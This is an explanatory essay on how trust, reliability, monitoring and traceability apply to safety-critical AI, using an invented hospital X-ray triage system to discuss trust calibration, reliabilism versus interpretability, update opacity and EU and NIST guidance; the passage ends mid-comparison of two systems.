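# Monitoring, traceability and user trust in safety-critical AI

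## What trust, reliability and traceability mean

A use of artificial intelligence (AI) is safety-critical when a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, as in reading medical scans, driving a car or running part of a railway. Many of the systems now used for such work learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers, and most of the people who depend on them cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Engineers, psychologists, doctors and philosophers have all asked what could still give those people good reason to depend on these systems.

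One common answer compares AI systems with older technologies. Few passengers could explain how an autopilot works, and few patients know how their tablets act on the body, but most of us would call it sensible to rely on both. Manufacturers and regulators test these products before release, monitor them in use, and keep records that help investigators work out what went wrong after a crash or a bad reaction. On this view, if those safeguards are enough for a tablet, they could be enough for an AI system, and users would not need to see inside it.

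The argument rests on predictability, monitoring and traceability. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, including when it will fail. It lets the user choose when to depend on the system and when to check it. For example, a driver who knows that lane-keeping stops working in heavy snow can take the wheel in time. Tests before release supply much of this knowledge, but only for the conditions that the testers tried. Monitoring is therefore needed too. It means measuring a system repeatedly or continuously after people have put it into use, and it should either give the user grounds to believe that earlier test results still hold or warn them that they don't. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the records to the inputs, system version, settings and human decisions behind it. It doesn't help the user at the moment of failure,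 but it may allow somebody to find the cause, fix it and take responsibility for it afterwards.

### An invented example

A hypothetical hospital system flags chest X-rays for a suspected collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at those images first. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the system reads 500 images a day, of which 10 are truly positive. In testing, it caught 90% of the positives (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

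If the test results carry over to the hospital, then on an average day the system flags 9 of the 10 collapsed lungs and misses one. It also flags 5% of the other 490 images, which makes 24 or 25 false alarms. The radiologist therefore gets 33 or 34 flags, and only about 27% of them are right. Of the roughly 466 images the system doesn't flag, one shows a collapsed lung, so about 99.8% of unflagged images are negative. That figure is high largely because 98% of all the images are negative to begin with.

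So even here, where every number is known, whether the radiologist can trust the system depends on whether it raises a flag. A flag is more likely to be wrong than right, while the absence of one is almost always correct, but the rare missed case is more dangerous than a false flag.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automation that predates current AI. In their widely cited review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust is thus a willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake, while reliance is the act of depending on it, whether or not the person trusts it.

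Trust in a system and reliance on it often don't match. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from a source they trust less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their own judgements about as much on the advice of either. A hospital that counts how often its radiologists open the X-ray system's output is therefore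 measuring reliance, while a survey asking staff whether they trust the system measures trust.

In a rival definition from 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition of trust in general, and they note that people rely on trust when direct observation becomes impractical. This is in tension with the argument from aircraft and medicines, which treats monitoring as a support for trust. Monitoring can still support trust because the people who monitor a system are different from those who have to trust it. The hospital can measure the X-ray system and the patient can't, so the patient has to trust both the hospital and the machine.

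Lee and See point out that people trust engineers less for any one engineer's ability than for the education and regulation behind the role. They also caution that trust based on a category or a set of rules can collapse when the situation stops being normal, because the assurances covered normal operation. This caution applies to certified AI as much as to certified engineers.

Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship. It consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it deserved. Everett and colleagues separate actual trustworthiness from the perceived kind, and either can exist without the other, since people form impressions of a machine quickly and from thin cues. Engineers can build a system that is safe and reliable, but they cannot build users' trust into it. (Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can strictly speaking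 trust a machine, only rely on it.)

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

The aim is calibrated trust, which is as high as the system's actual performance warrants and no higher. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces this idea to work by the human-factors researcher Muir in 1987. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against system capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. The graph is hard to apply because trust and capability have no common unit, and because someone has to know the system's capability to judge whether a user's trust fits it. Unless that capability is measured in service, a user's trust will match it only by chance.

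Trust that is about right overall can still mislead, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A radiologist with high functional specificity treats a flag from the X-ray system as weak evidence and the absence of a flag as much stronger evidence. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines in March and the system starts to miss more, a radiologist with high temporal specificity trusts the system less from March.

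The usual terms for a mismatch between trust and reliability come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation. They use "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped.

The standard example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. According to Lee and See, the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The crew's trust may have suited the system as it worked before the malfunction, but it did not fall when the system failed, which looks like a lack of temporal specificity.

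Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills that Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Zuboff also quotes a process operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerisation had removed him from those cues. People who lose the evidence they once used to check a process, and get nothing they can read in its place, have some reason to be reluctant to rely on automation.

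Both problems occur in medicine. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) report that frequent medication warnings with low specificity wear clinicians down until they override many of them, and that researchers have linked these overrides to a higher risk of prescribing errors. They also report that over-reliance on computer-aided detection can make radiologists read images less well. The invented X-ray system could produce both effects in one person. Nearly three in four of its flags are false, so a radiologist may start dismissing its flags. The system is almost always right when it does not flag an image, so the same radiologist may also stop examining unflagged images closely. The radiologist's overall trust score on a questionnaire could stay moderate throughout.

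### Muir's account: predictability, dependability and faith

Calibration describes how well trust fits. It leaves open what the trust rests on, and here most later work builds on Muir. As Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, recounts, Muir took a model of trust between people in close relationships, by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, and applied it to machines. It has three elements:

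- Predictability concerns acts. The machine behaves consistently in a given situation.
- Dependability concerns dispositions. The operator can count on the machine as a whole, rather than on this or that component.
- Faith concerns the future. The operator expects the machine to cope with situations that go beyond the evidence so far.

Muir uses "predictability" in a narrower sense than the one in the argument from aircraft and medicines. A machine can be consistently wrong, and an operator familiar with its behaviour may still not know when it will fail.

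Muir expected trust in a new machine to develop as Rempel and colleagues had proposed for couples. People would first judge its predictability from what it does, then form a view of its dependability, and only later have faith in it. Muir and Moray (1996) tested this in *Trust in automation. Part II* with a simulated milk-pasteurising plant. A heater warmed raw milk, which went to the output vat if it was at the right temperature, back through the heater if it was too cool, and to waste if it was so hot that it burned. Participants could run the pump themselves or leave it to the automatic controller, and they answered questions about their trust after each session. Their overall trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, but it developed in the reverse of the expected order. Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, followed by dependability and later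 predictability.

Lee rebuilt the plant in software some two decades later and got a third answer. Dependability was in general the best predictor of trust throughout, first with twelve male students, then in a driving simulator and with a group of engineering students. But among the engineering students, faith became the best predictor when they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked, which is surprising if faith is seen as a substitute for understanding. All three studies rest on questionnaires, and the two with the pasteurising plant used only students, so the order in which trust develops looks unsettled, though Muir's three elements have held up better than the order she proposed.

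### Lee and See's account: performance, process and purpose

Lee and See deal with the conflicting orders by dropping the idea of stages. In their account, which develops earlier work by Lee and Moray, people can draw on three kinds of information about a system, starting with any of them. For instance, participants who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a good deal of faith in it before they had seen it do much.

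| Kind of information | What it describes | Nearest term in Muir | For the invented X-ray system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, now and in the past | Predictability | It caught 90% of collapsed lungs in testing |
| Process | How the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Dependability | Which features of an image lead to a flag |
| Purpose | Why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended | Faith | It puts urgent images first and does not replace the radiologist |

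Performance corresponds to reliability, which is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions and over a stated period. Lee and See name reliability first among the characteristics of performance, and when they sort earlier researchers' terms into their own three groups, they put "reliability" under performance each time. "It catches 90% of collapsed lungs" is not a statement of reliability until someone specifies which patients, machines and months it covers.

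Process corresponds to understanding how or why a system produces its outputs. Lee and See compare it to what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called understandability, and they expect operators to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of the task. Zuboff's observations fit this scheme, since the workers she studied went from trial and error (performance) to understanding (process) to a leap of faith (purpose). But the match between process and understanding is looser than the first match, because process also includes qualities like integrity, openness and consistency, which Lee and See carried over from trust between people and which have no obvious counterpart in an image classifier. The terms are also not used consistently. Lee and See treat predictability as part of performance in their main discussion, but their table lists one older study's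 "predictability" under process.

Under the argument from aircraft and medicines, predictability and monitoring both give the user performance information. Traceability shows how an outcome came about, but it mostly covers the process around the model. A complete log for one X-ray could show which version of the software read the image, what threshold it used and which doctor dismissed the flag, yet nobody might be able to explain why the model flagged the image. If the developer states plainly what the system is for, the user also gets purpose information. The user still lacks process information in the sense of how the algorithm works.

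Lee and See warn that trust resting on a single basis can be volatile, while trust resting on several tends to be stable. Trust in someone's motives also breaks less easily than trust in reliable performance alone. The underlying findings come from relationships between people, so applying them to software is partly a guess. Lee and See also allow that people can infer one kind of information from another, so a long record of good performance supports conclusions about the mechanism that produced it. A radiologist who has watched the X-ray system get two years of images right may reasonably conclude that it responds to something real in the lung. The argument is most open to attack on whether that inference is good enough to substitute for understanding.

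## Choosing whether trust should rest on reliability or on understanding

A radiologist may conclude, after an X-ray system has performed well for two years, that it responds to something real in the lung. The radiologist is inferring how the system works from how well it performs. Some philosophers think this inference is unnecessary, because good evidence that a system is reliable justifies belief in its next output, whatever goes on inside it. Others hold that in safety-critical work people should not depend on an output unless somebody can explain how the system reached it.

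For a hospital or a railway, the disagreement is partly about money. Showing that a system is reliable takes trials, reference data and staff time. Understanding may require giving up a complex model for a simpler one, or paying for tools that try to explain the complex one.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

The case for reliability is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation of how it works. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that some scholars use the aspirin example to question whether physicians need to understand how their AI tools work, since uncertainty about mechanisms is already normal in medicine.

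Medicine has many plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Doctors later gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone-marrow transplants, a treatment that also had a plausible theory behind it and also did harm. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because more of those taking the supplements developed lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most of them had a theory behind them.

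In all these cases the trial was a better guide than the explanation. If a hospital has to choose between an opaque system that tests well and a transparent one that tests worse, choosing the transparent one will harm some patients unless its transparency brings a benefit that makes up for the worse performance.

The comparison with drugs has two problems. First, aspirin's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but an AI system may change with every software update, and its inputs may change with every new scanner. Second, a randomised drug trial shows that the drug caused the improvement, whereas a test on stored X-rays shows only that the system's outputs matched the labels. A hospital can solve the second problem by running a randomised trial of the AI system and measuring patient outcomes.

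The argument may not extend far beyond medicine. Structural engineers know almost all the causes that determine whether a bridge will carry its load, so we rightly expect them to explain why it will. Much of a railway's signalling is understood more like a bridge than like lithium, so an operator who wants to put an opaque system there can't use the doctors' excuse that nobody knows the mechanism anyway.

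### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, a paper on computer simulations such as models of how an epidemic spreads, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned the case for reliability into a theory of justification. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is right, and essentially opaque when nobody with human limits could know all of that. Durán and Formanek restate the problem in terms of checking. A simulation goes through so many steps, so fast, that no person can access them all, or could work through them even with access. If justified belief required such a check, scientists would have no good reason to believe most simulations.

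Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true results. Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is no better than a good cup that a bad machine made by luck, but the reliable machine is more likely to make the next cup good too.

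This definition doesn't mention the inside of the machine, so the theory doesn't require anyone to see it. Traditional reliabilism doesn't require the drinker to know that the machine is reliable either. Durán and Formanek disagree with that part. They hold that someone who calls a checking procedure reliable must be able to give reasons, and that those reasons need support in turn, though they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. This amendment is essential for a deployer, because a patient has no grounds to trust a system that happens to be reliable if nobody has evidence that it is.

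Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence of reliability. The first pairs verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

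*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied the theory to medical AI and argued that opaque algorithms are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. The theory does not fit medical AI perfectly, because verification compares a program with a mathematical model that scientists wrote beforehand, and developers do not write such a model of a collapsed lung before training an image classifier.

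In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in general and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". Any feature of how people specify, build, use or maintain an algorithm can be an indicator if it counts towards the algorithm's reliability.

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, and also the handling of data, the choice of benchmarks and the treatment of errors. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no separate safety mechanism to stop a software fault from doing harm.
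- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the system's categories connect with an established body of knowledge, and whether people with the right expertise helped to shape it. For the X-ray system, one would ask who decided what counted as a collapsed lung in the training images.
- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people examine the system, try to replicate its results, argue about it, and accept or reject it.

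Durán draws a comparison with the microscope, which people consider reliable because its makers used the laws of optics, because observers know what they are looking for, and because a scientific community can reject a bad observation. The comparison supports basing trust on understanding at least as much as basing it on reliability, because the laws of optics explain how a microscope works, and users of a deep neural network have no such explanation.

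Durán's other main example is more persuasive. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks members of one group above those of the other. Durán treats that as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which is not quite the same thing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not look like just memorisation. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with the distance between a person's eyes. Looking inside the network would reveal which facial measurements it used, but could not show that they are evidence of crime. He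 allows in a footnote that an explanation made after the fact might expose the lack of any scientifically relevant feature.

Computational reliabilism is much more demanding than trusting a good test score. Durán says explicitly that reliability is a propensity to get most cases right over an appropriate range, not just a track record. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use, because a deployer can't observe a propensity and has to estimate it from a track record and an argument that the record covers the right range. Durán gives no weights for the indicators of reliability and no way to settle conflicts between them. If an X-ray system has excellent accuracy figures but the hospital's most experienced radiologists think its categories are wrong, the hospital can't use the theory to decide what to do.

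### Why critics ask for understanding

Bailey (2023) makes the opposing case in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, arguing that trust depends on being able to anticipate behaviour. On this view, the most powerful AI systems fail a basic requirement for trust because nobody can follow what happens among their trillions of parameters well enough to anticipate what they will do. The essay, which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, describes a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. Bailey holds that a human driver could explain the choice afterwards but the car could not.

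The fact that nobody understands a system doesn't show that nobody can predict it. Nobody can explain a single flag from the invented X-ray system, yet the hospital can predict that about 27% of its flags will be right. Doctors could also predict what aspirin would do before anyone understood how it worked. But without understanding the X-ray system, people can't easily predict which of its flags will be right, or how it will behave in a situation unlike those in the tests. Bailey's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about unfamiliar situations, which may well include a child running into the road. He also complains that training leaves an AI with a largely static picture of the world. That is a weakness when the world changes, but it should make the system's past behaviour a better guide to its future behaviour.

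The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued in 2021 that trust requires transparency. He also accepted that the available tools for opening black boxes make them clearer to only a few observers. He proposed improving the trustworthiness of the whole system of people, institutions and machines in which an AI operates. Someone who starts from his premise may therefore ask for much the same audits and records as someone who bases trust on reliability.

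In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models built from the start to be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow their workings directly, rather than black boxes explained afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. She reasoned that if the imitation were perfect, people could use the simpler model and discard the original. In practice it misdescribes the original in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

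In one of Rudin's examples, from American courts, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. Where the data consist of meaningful items like these, she considers the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth. If she is right, the argument from aspirin is much weaker for such data, because it assumed that transparency reduces accuracy. Medical images are a harder case for her, because an individual pixel means nothing to a radiologist and a network has to learn its own features.

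A study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows how understanding a model can reveal a dangerous flaw. A neural network predicted which patients would die more accurately than the alternatives did, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed that care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

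An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem, since the predictions were right for the patients on record. Caruana's team found it by reading a model. A reliabilist can still describe what went wrong. The hospital would have been using the score to choose treatments, and nobody had tested it for that. But the reliabilist's remedy is to test the score on real admissions, which would reveal the fault only by harming patients in the trial.

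Explanations produced after the fact are a weaker form of understanding, and reliabilists have made the stronger case about them. One widely used method, LIME, builds a small interpretable model around a single prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output.

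In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues called such explanations a "false hope" for decisions about single patients. A heat map over the top of a lung shows where the system found something but not what it found, so the doctor has to guess whether it responded to, say, the edge of the lung or a tube lying across it. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough testing, inside and outside the hospital where a system was developed, and thought explanations were more useful to developers looking for faults across many cases. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites experiments in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* adds that explanations from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism.

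Some authors defend approximate explanations anyway. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, they can improve a clinician's working grasp of a system and help the clinician justify a decision. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are strictly false, so a simplified model of a neural network could also give real understanding. I.e. an explanation can be good enough for learning a system's habits over many cases and still be too rough to settle what to do about the patient in bed four. (The measured effects of explanations on users' decisions are a separate question.)

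### Predicting behaviour and knowing reasons

People disagree partly because they trust on two different grounds, which Danks (2017) distinguishes in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down. He trusts his wife because he knows her values, beliefs and personality, so he knows why she acts as she does even when she surprises him. Trust based on knowing someone's reasons extends more easily to new situations. For example, his wife can't say exactly how he will drive tomorrow, but she knows how he thinks when he drives.

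Danks doubts that either basis for trust suits a self-driving car. People want such a car because it can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, but that flexibility also makes it harder to predict. Passengers also can't learn the reasons for its actions by watching it. When a ball rolls into the street, most human drivers slow down in case a child is running after it. The car may detect only an obstacle and swerve without slowing. A passenger who had watched it avoid obstacles safely for a year might have concluded that it was looking out for children, and would discover the mistake only when a child ran into the street.

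This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mechanism from good performance, because people assume the system uses the mechanism they would have used themselves. It is less serious for a system with a narrow task. The X-ray system makes no plans and has only two possible outputs, so a hospital can mostly rely on predicting its behaviour without understanding how it works, whereas a car in city traffic constantly meets unusual combinations of circumstances.

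*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to calling prediction "trust". What Ryan calls the rational account defines trusting someone as predicting from their past behaviour that they will do what one needs. Affective accounts add that the trusted person acts out of goodwill, and normative accounts that the person accepts an obligation and can be blamed for breaking it. AI can meet only the rational account, which Ryan argues describes mere reliance. One test is how people feel when things go wrong. They feel disappointed when a lift breaks down but betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. In an example Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they have no reason to trust him.

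This dispute is partly about words. Psychologists such as Lee and See use "trust" for a willingness to depend on something, and the rational account fits that definition. Ryan's argument also doesn't change the evidence needed, because relying on a machine requires good grounds just as much as trusting it does. But the argument matters in practice, because calling a system trustworthy can let the people who built and run it escape responsibility. Ryan insists that trust in the strict sense belongs to those people and their organisations. A patient can rely on the X-ray system, but only the hospital can betray the patient, for example by continuing to use the system after noticing that its error rate has doubled.

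### Which new cases are like the old ones

Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. The hardest objection to reliabilism is that every case a doctor faces is new, so somebody has to judge whether it is similar enough to the past cases on record.

Suppose the invented X-ray system has now read images of 1,000 collapsed lungs and caught 900 of them. Every new patient differs from all of those patients in countless ways, most of which don't matter. We can't use the record to learn which differences matter by having it cover every kind of patient, because just twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million combinations.

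Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and that the system has partly learned to look for the tube.

| Images of collapsed lungs | Number | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| Without a chest drain | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% figure is correct, but it is of little use to the untreated patients, whom the hospital most wants to find. The system misses about one in three of them. Patients with a drain already have a doctor who knows about the lung. The figure of 900 out of 1,000 gives no reason to separate images with a drain from those without. To think of doing that, someone has to know what a drain is and that learning systems pick up shortcuts of this kind.

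The same division causes trouble when the system and a doctor disagree. If reliability justifies belief, it seems sensible to defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Hatherley objects that which is more reliable depends on the group in which they are compared, which could be the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group. If a radiologist catches 85% of collapsed lungs with or without a drain, the system is better overall, at 90%, but much worse on untreated patients, at 66%. It's obvious which group matters in this example, but it may not be for an elderly patient with emphysema who came in on a Sunday.

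A reliabilist can accept all of this and still deny that anyone needs to look inside the algorithm. Knowledge of lungs, drains and datasets exposed the problem, and Durán already counts such knowledge among his indicators, under scientific practice and expert knowledge. Once somebody suspects the drains, the hospital can test the suspicion from outside by scoring the two groups separately, or by digitally removing the drain from an image and seeing whether the flag disappears.

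This reply falls short because medical knowledge suggests only differences that matter to doctors. Hatherley notes that machine learning systems can give badly wrong answers when someone changes an image's lighting or orientation or adds noise. A new scanner may leave a faint pattern that no radiologist would notice but that changes the system's output. People who don't know what the system responds to can't be sure they have listed every difference that might affect it. A faithful account of its workings would help, but the available tools give only approximations for large image models.

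The objection seems to succeed against trust based only on a track record. Computational reliabilism withstands it, but only because it also relies on a good deal of understanding. Developers and the hospital's own specialists need to understand the setting and how such systems usually fail, though the individual radiologist can do without most of this knowledge. Anything nobody understands should then be stated as a limit on the claim of reliability. For example, the hospital might use the system only for adults and on the scanner models included in the test, and report sensitivity only for patients without a drain.

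Durán concedes that an algorithm may be reliable only "locally". His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account it did well in the United States (although he also cites reports that many of the claims for it were exaggerated), while in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' judgement. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong. But anyone familiar with cancer care in several countries could have asked beforehand whether patients and treatments were alike, and that question could not have been settled from an American success rate.

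### What happens to the record after an update

Developers retrain medical AI systems, often because new equipment or a changing patient population has made them less accurate. Hatherley argues that this creates a further kind of opacity, called update opacity, in which even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor might enter the same findings for two practically identical patients, one before an update and one after it, and get different diagnoses. If hospitals update their copies separately on local data, a doctor who works at two of them could get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day.

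The newer output isn't necessarily better. Adding data to a training set sometimes lowers overall accuracy or makes a model worse for a particular group, and even changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. Users also learn from experience when to believe a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Hatherley cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues, which found that the joint performance of people and AI dropped steeply after an update, until the users had adjusted.

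Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring the disruption with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old X-ray system catches 90 of 100 collapsed lungs and the new one catches 92. The new version finds 8 of the 10 that the old one missed, but it also misses 6 that the old one caught. Its compatibility score is 84 out of 90, or about 93%. The total improves slightly, but the six new misses are among the kinds of images that a radiologist has learned the old version handled well and no longer checks as carefully.

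How much of a system's reliability record still applies after an update depends on how well engineers understand the change. When they alter one module of conventional, well-structured software, they can often give good reasons why the rest should behave as before, and so keep most of the old evidence. Retraining a neural network, however, may change parameters throughout. Unless engineers can tell what those changes do, the cautious course is to treat the new version as a new system that shares only its design and developer with the old one.

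Reliabilists respond to this by calling for more measurement. Under Durán's theory, every claim of reliability is provisional, and a system that keeps failing no longer counts as reliable. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggest assessing the human and the AI together as one process. Cases where the pair made fewer errors than either would have made alone then count as evidence that the process is reliable. They also want reports on such teams to cover stability under updates. They acknowledge that this evidence comes late, because nobody can score a decision until the right answer is known, and that a poor doctor and a poor system can pass the test by making slightly fewer errors together than either would alone. This approach therefore has the least evidence in the weeks after an update, when users are most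 likely to misjudge the system.

The other reply is that critics apply a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and colleagues can't look inside their heads. Hatherley answers that one can ask a human expert why the advice has changed, that people's judgement is less easily upset by small changes in what they learn, and that one AI system can affect millions of decisions at once. The point about scale seems the strongest, because when one doctor develops a bad habit, other doctors usually don't develop it at the same time. Asking for reasons helps only if the reasons are accurate, and people don't always know why they decided something.

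### How the EU and NIST arrange the two

Official guidance has not chosen between reliability and understanding. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI make "explicability" one of four basic principles. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, it asked for other measures, including traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The group said that how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious an error would be.

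The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, starts with reliability. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and makes "valid and reliable" a necessary condition and the base for the others. Being explainable and interpretable is one of those others. Accountability and transparency relate to all the rest.

Under the European guidelines, the deployer of an opaque X-ray system with excellent test results has to make up for the missing explanation. Under NIST's framework, the deployer has met the basic condition of reliability and has to weigh explainability along with safety, privacy, fairness and the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Neither document is binding law or requires an explanation of every output.

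One weakness of the European fallback is that a log mostly covers the process around the model. A hospital that gives a patient the log instead of a reason hasn't explained the decision, and for some patients and some decisions that won't be enough.

### Deciding who needs reasons

Evidence that an output is probably right is not enough to decide whether someone should act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) make this point against Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and add that in medicine the two questions are not always clearly separate. Páez similarly says that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and willingness to take risks. Two patients could read the same record and reasonably make different choices.

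A deployer therefore does better to consider each decision separately than to choose one approach for the whole system. For the hypothetical X-ray system, the list of decisions might look like this.

| Decision | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which image the radiologist reads first | A record | A false flag costs a few minutes, and the radiologist still reads every image |
| Whether to overrule a radiologist who disagrees | Reasons, or a second human reading | The record may favour the system overall and the radiologist for this kind of patient |
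| Whether another hospital can use the system | A record, plus an understanding of what differs between the hospitals | The old record may not cover the new patients or scanners |
| Whether to install an update | A new record, plus whatever the developer can say about the change | The old record belongs to the old version |
| What to tell a patient whose collapsed lung the system missed | Reasons as far as anyone can find them, and a full log | The patient is entitled to an account and may want to challenge it |

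A record of reliability is most likely to be enough when the same kind of decision comes up many times, the right answer becomes known soon afterwards and mistakes can be corrected. Understanding the system's reasons becomes more important when the case is unusual, when a person is responsible for overruling the system, or when someone affected by a decision has a right to contest it. The time available also matters. A passenger cannot use an explanation in the half second before an automatic train brakes, so the passenger's trust can rest only on a good record. An engineer deciding whether the same braking system may run on a line with steeper gradients and more leaves on the track has weeks to think, and should be able to say why the old results would still hold there.

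If a decision needs reasons, it makes sense to start with Rudin's advice and find out whether an interpretable model would perform about as well. For data such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses it often may, and then the deployer gives up little by using it. If it performs clearly worse, the deployer has to compare the extra errors with the faults that people could find by reading the model, like the one in the pneumonia data, although nobody can reliably quantify faults that haven't been found yet. Accepting a slightly less accurate model would be reasonable for deciding whom to admit to hospital, but much less so for ordering images that a radiologist will read by the end of the day anyway.

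## Stating what the system will do and showing that it does it

Once a deployer decides that a good record is enough for some decision, someone must specify what the record has to show. A single accuracy figure is a poor standard, because two systems with similar accuracy can be very different to work with.

### Right more often, or wrong in known places

Suppose a hospital can choose between two systems for reading a batch of 1,000 X-rays. System A is right 95% of the time, and nobody has found a pattern in its 50 errors. System B is right only 90% of the time, but its 100 errors are exactly the 100 images that came from portable scanners. System B is therefore more predictable than System A, even though it is less reliable.

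If the hospital uses either system alone, it should choose A. But suppose it also has a radiologist who has time to read 100 of the images and gets 95% of them right. With B, the radiologist reads the portable images and makes about 5 errors, and B makes none on the rest. With A, nobody knows which images the radiologist should read, so they are picked at random. The radiologist again makes about 5 errors, but A makes about 45 on the other 900 images. The total for the same amount of work is therefore about 50 errors with A, compared with about 5 with B, even though A is more accurate on its own.

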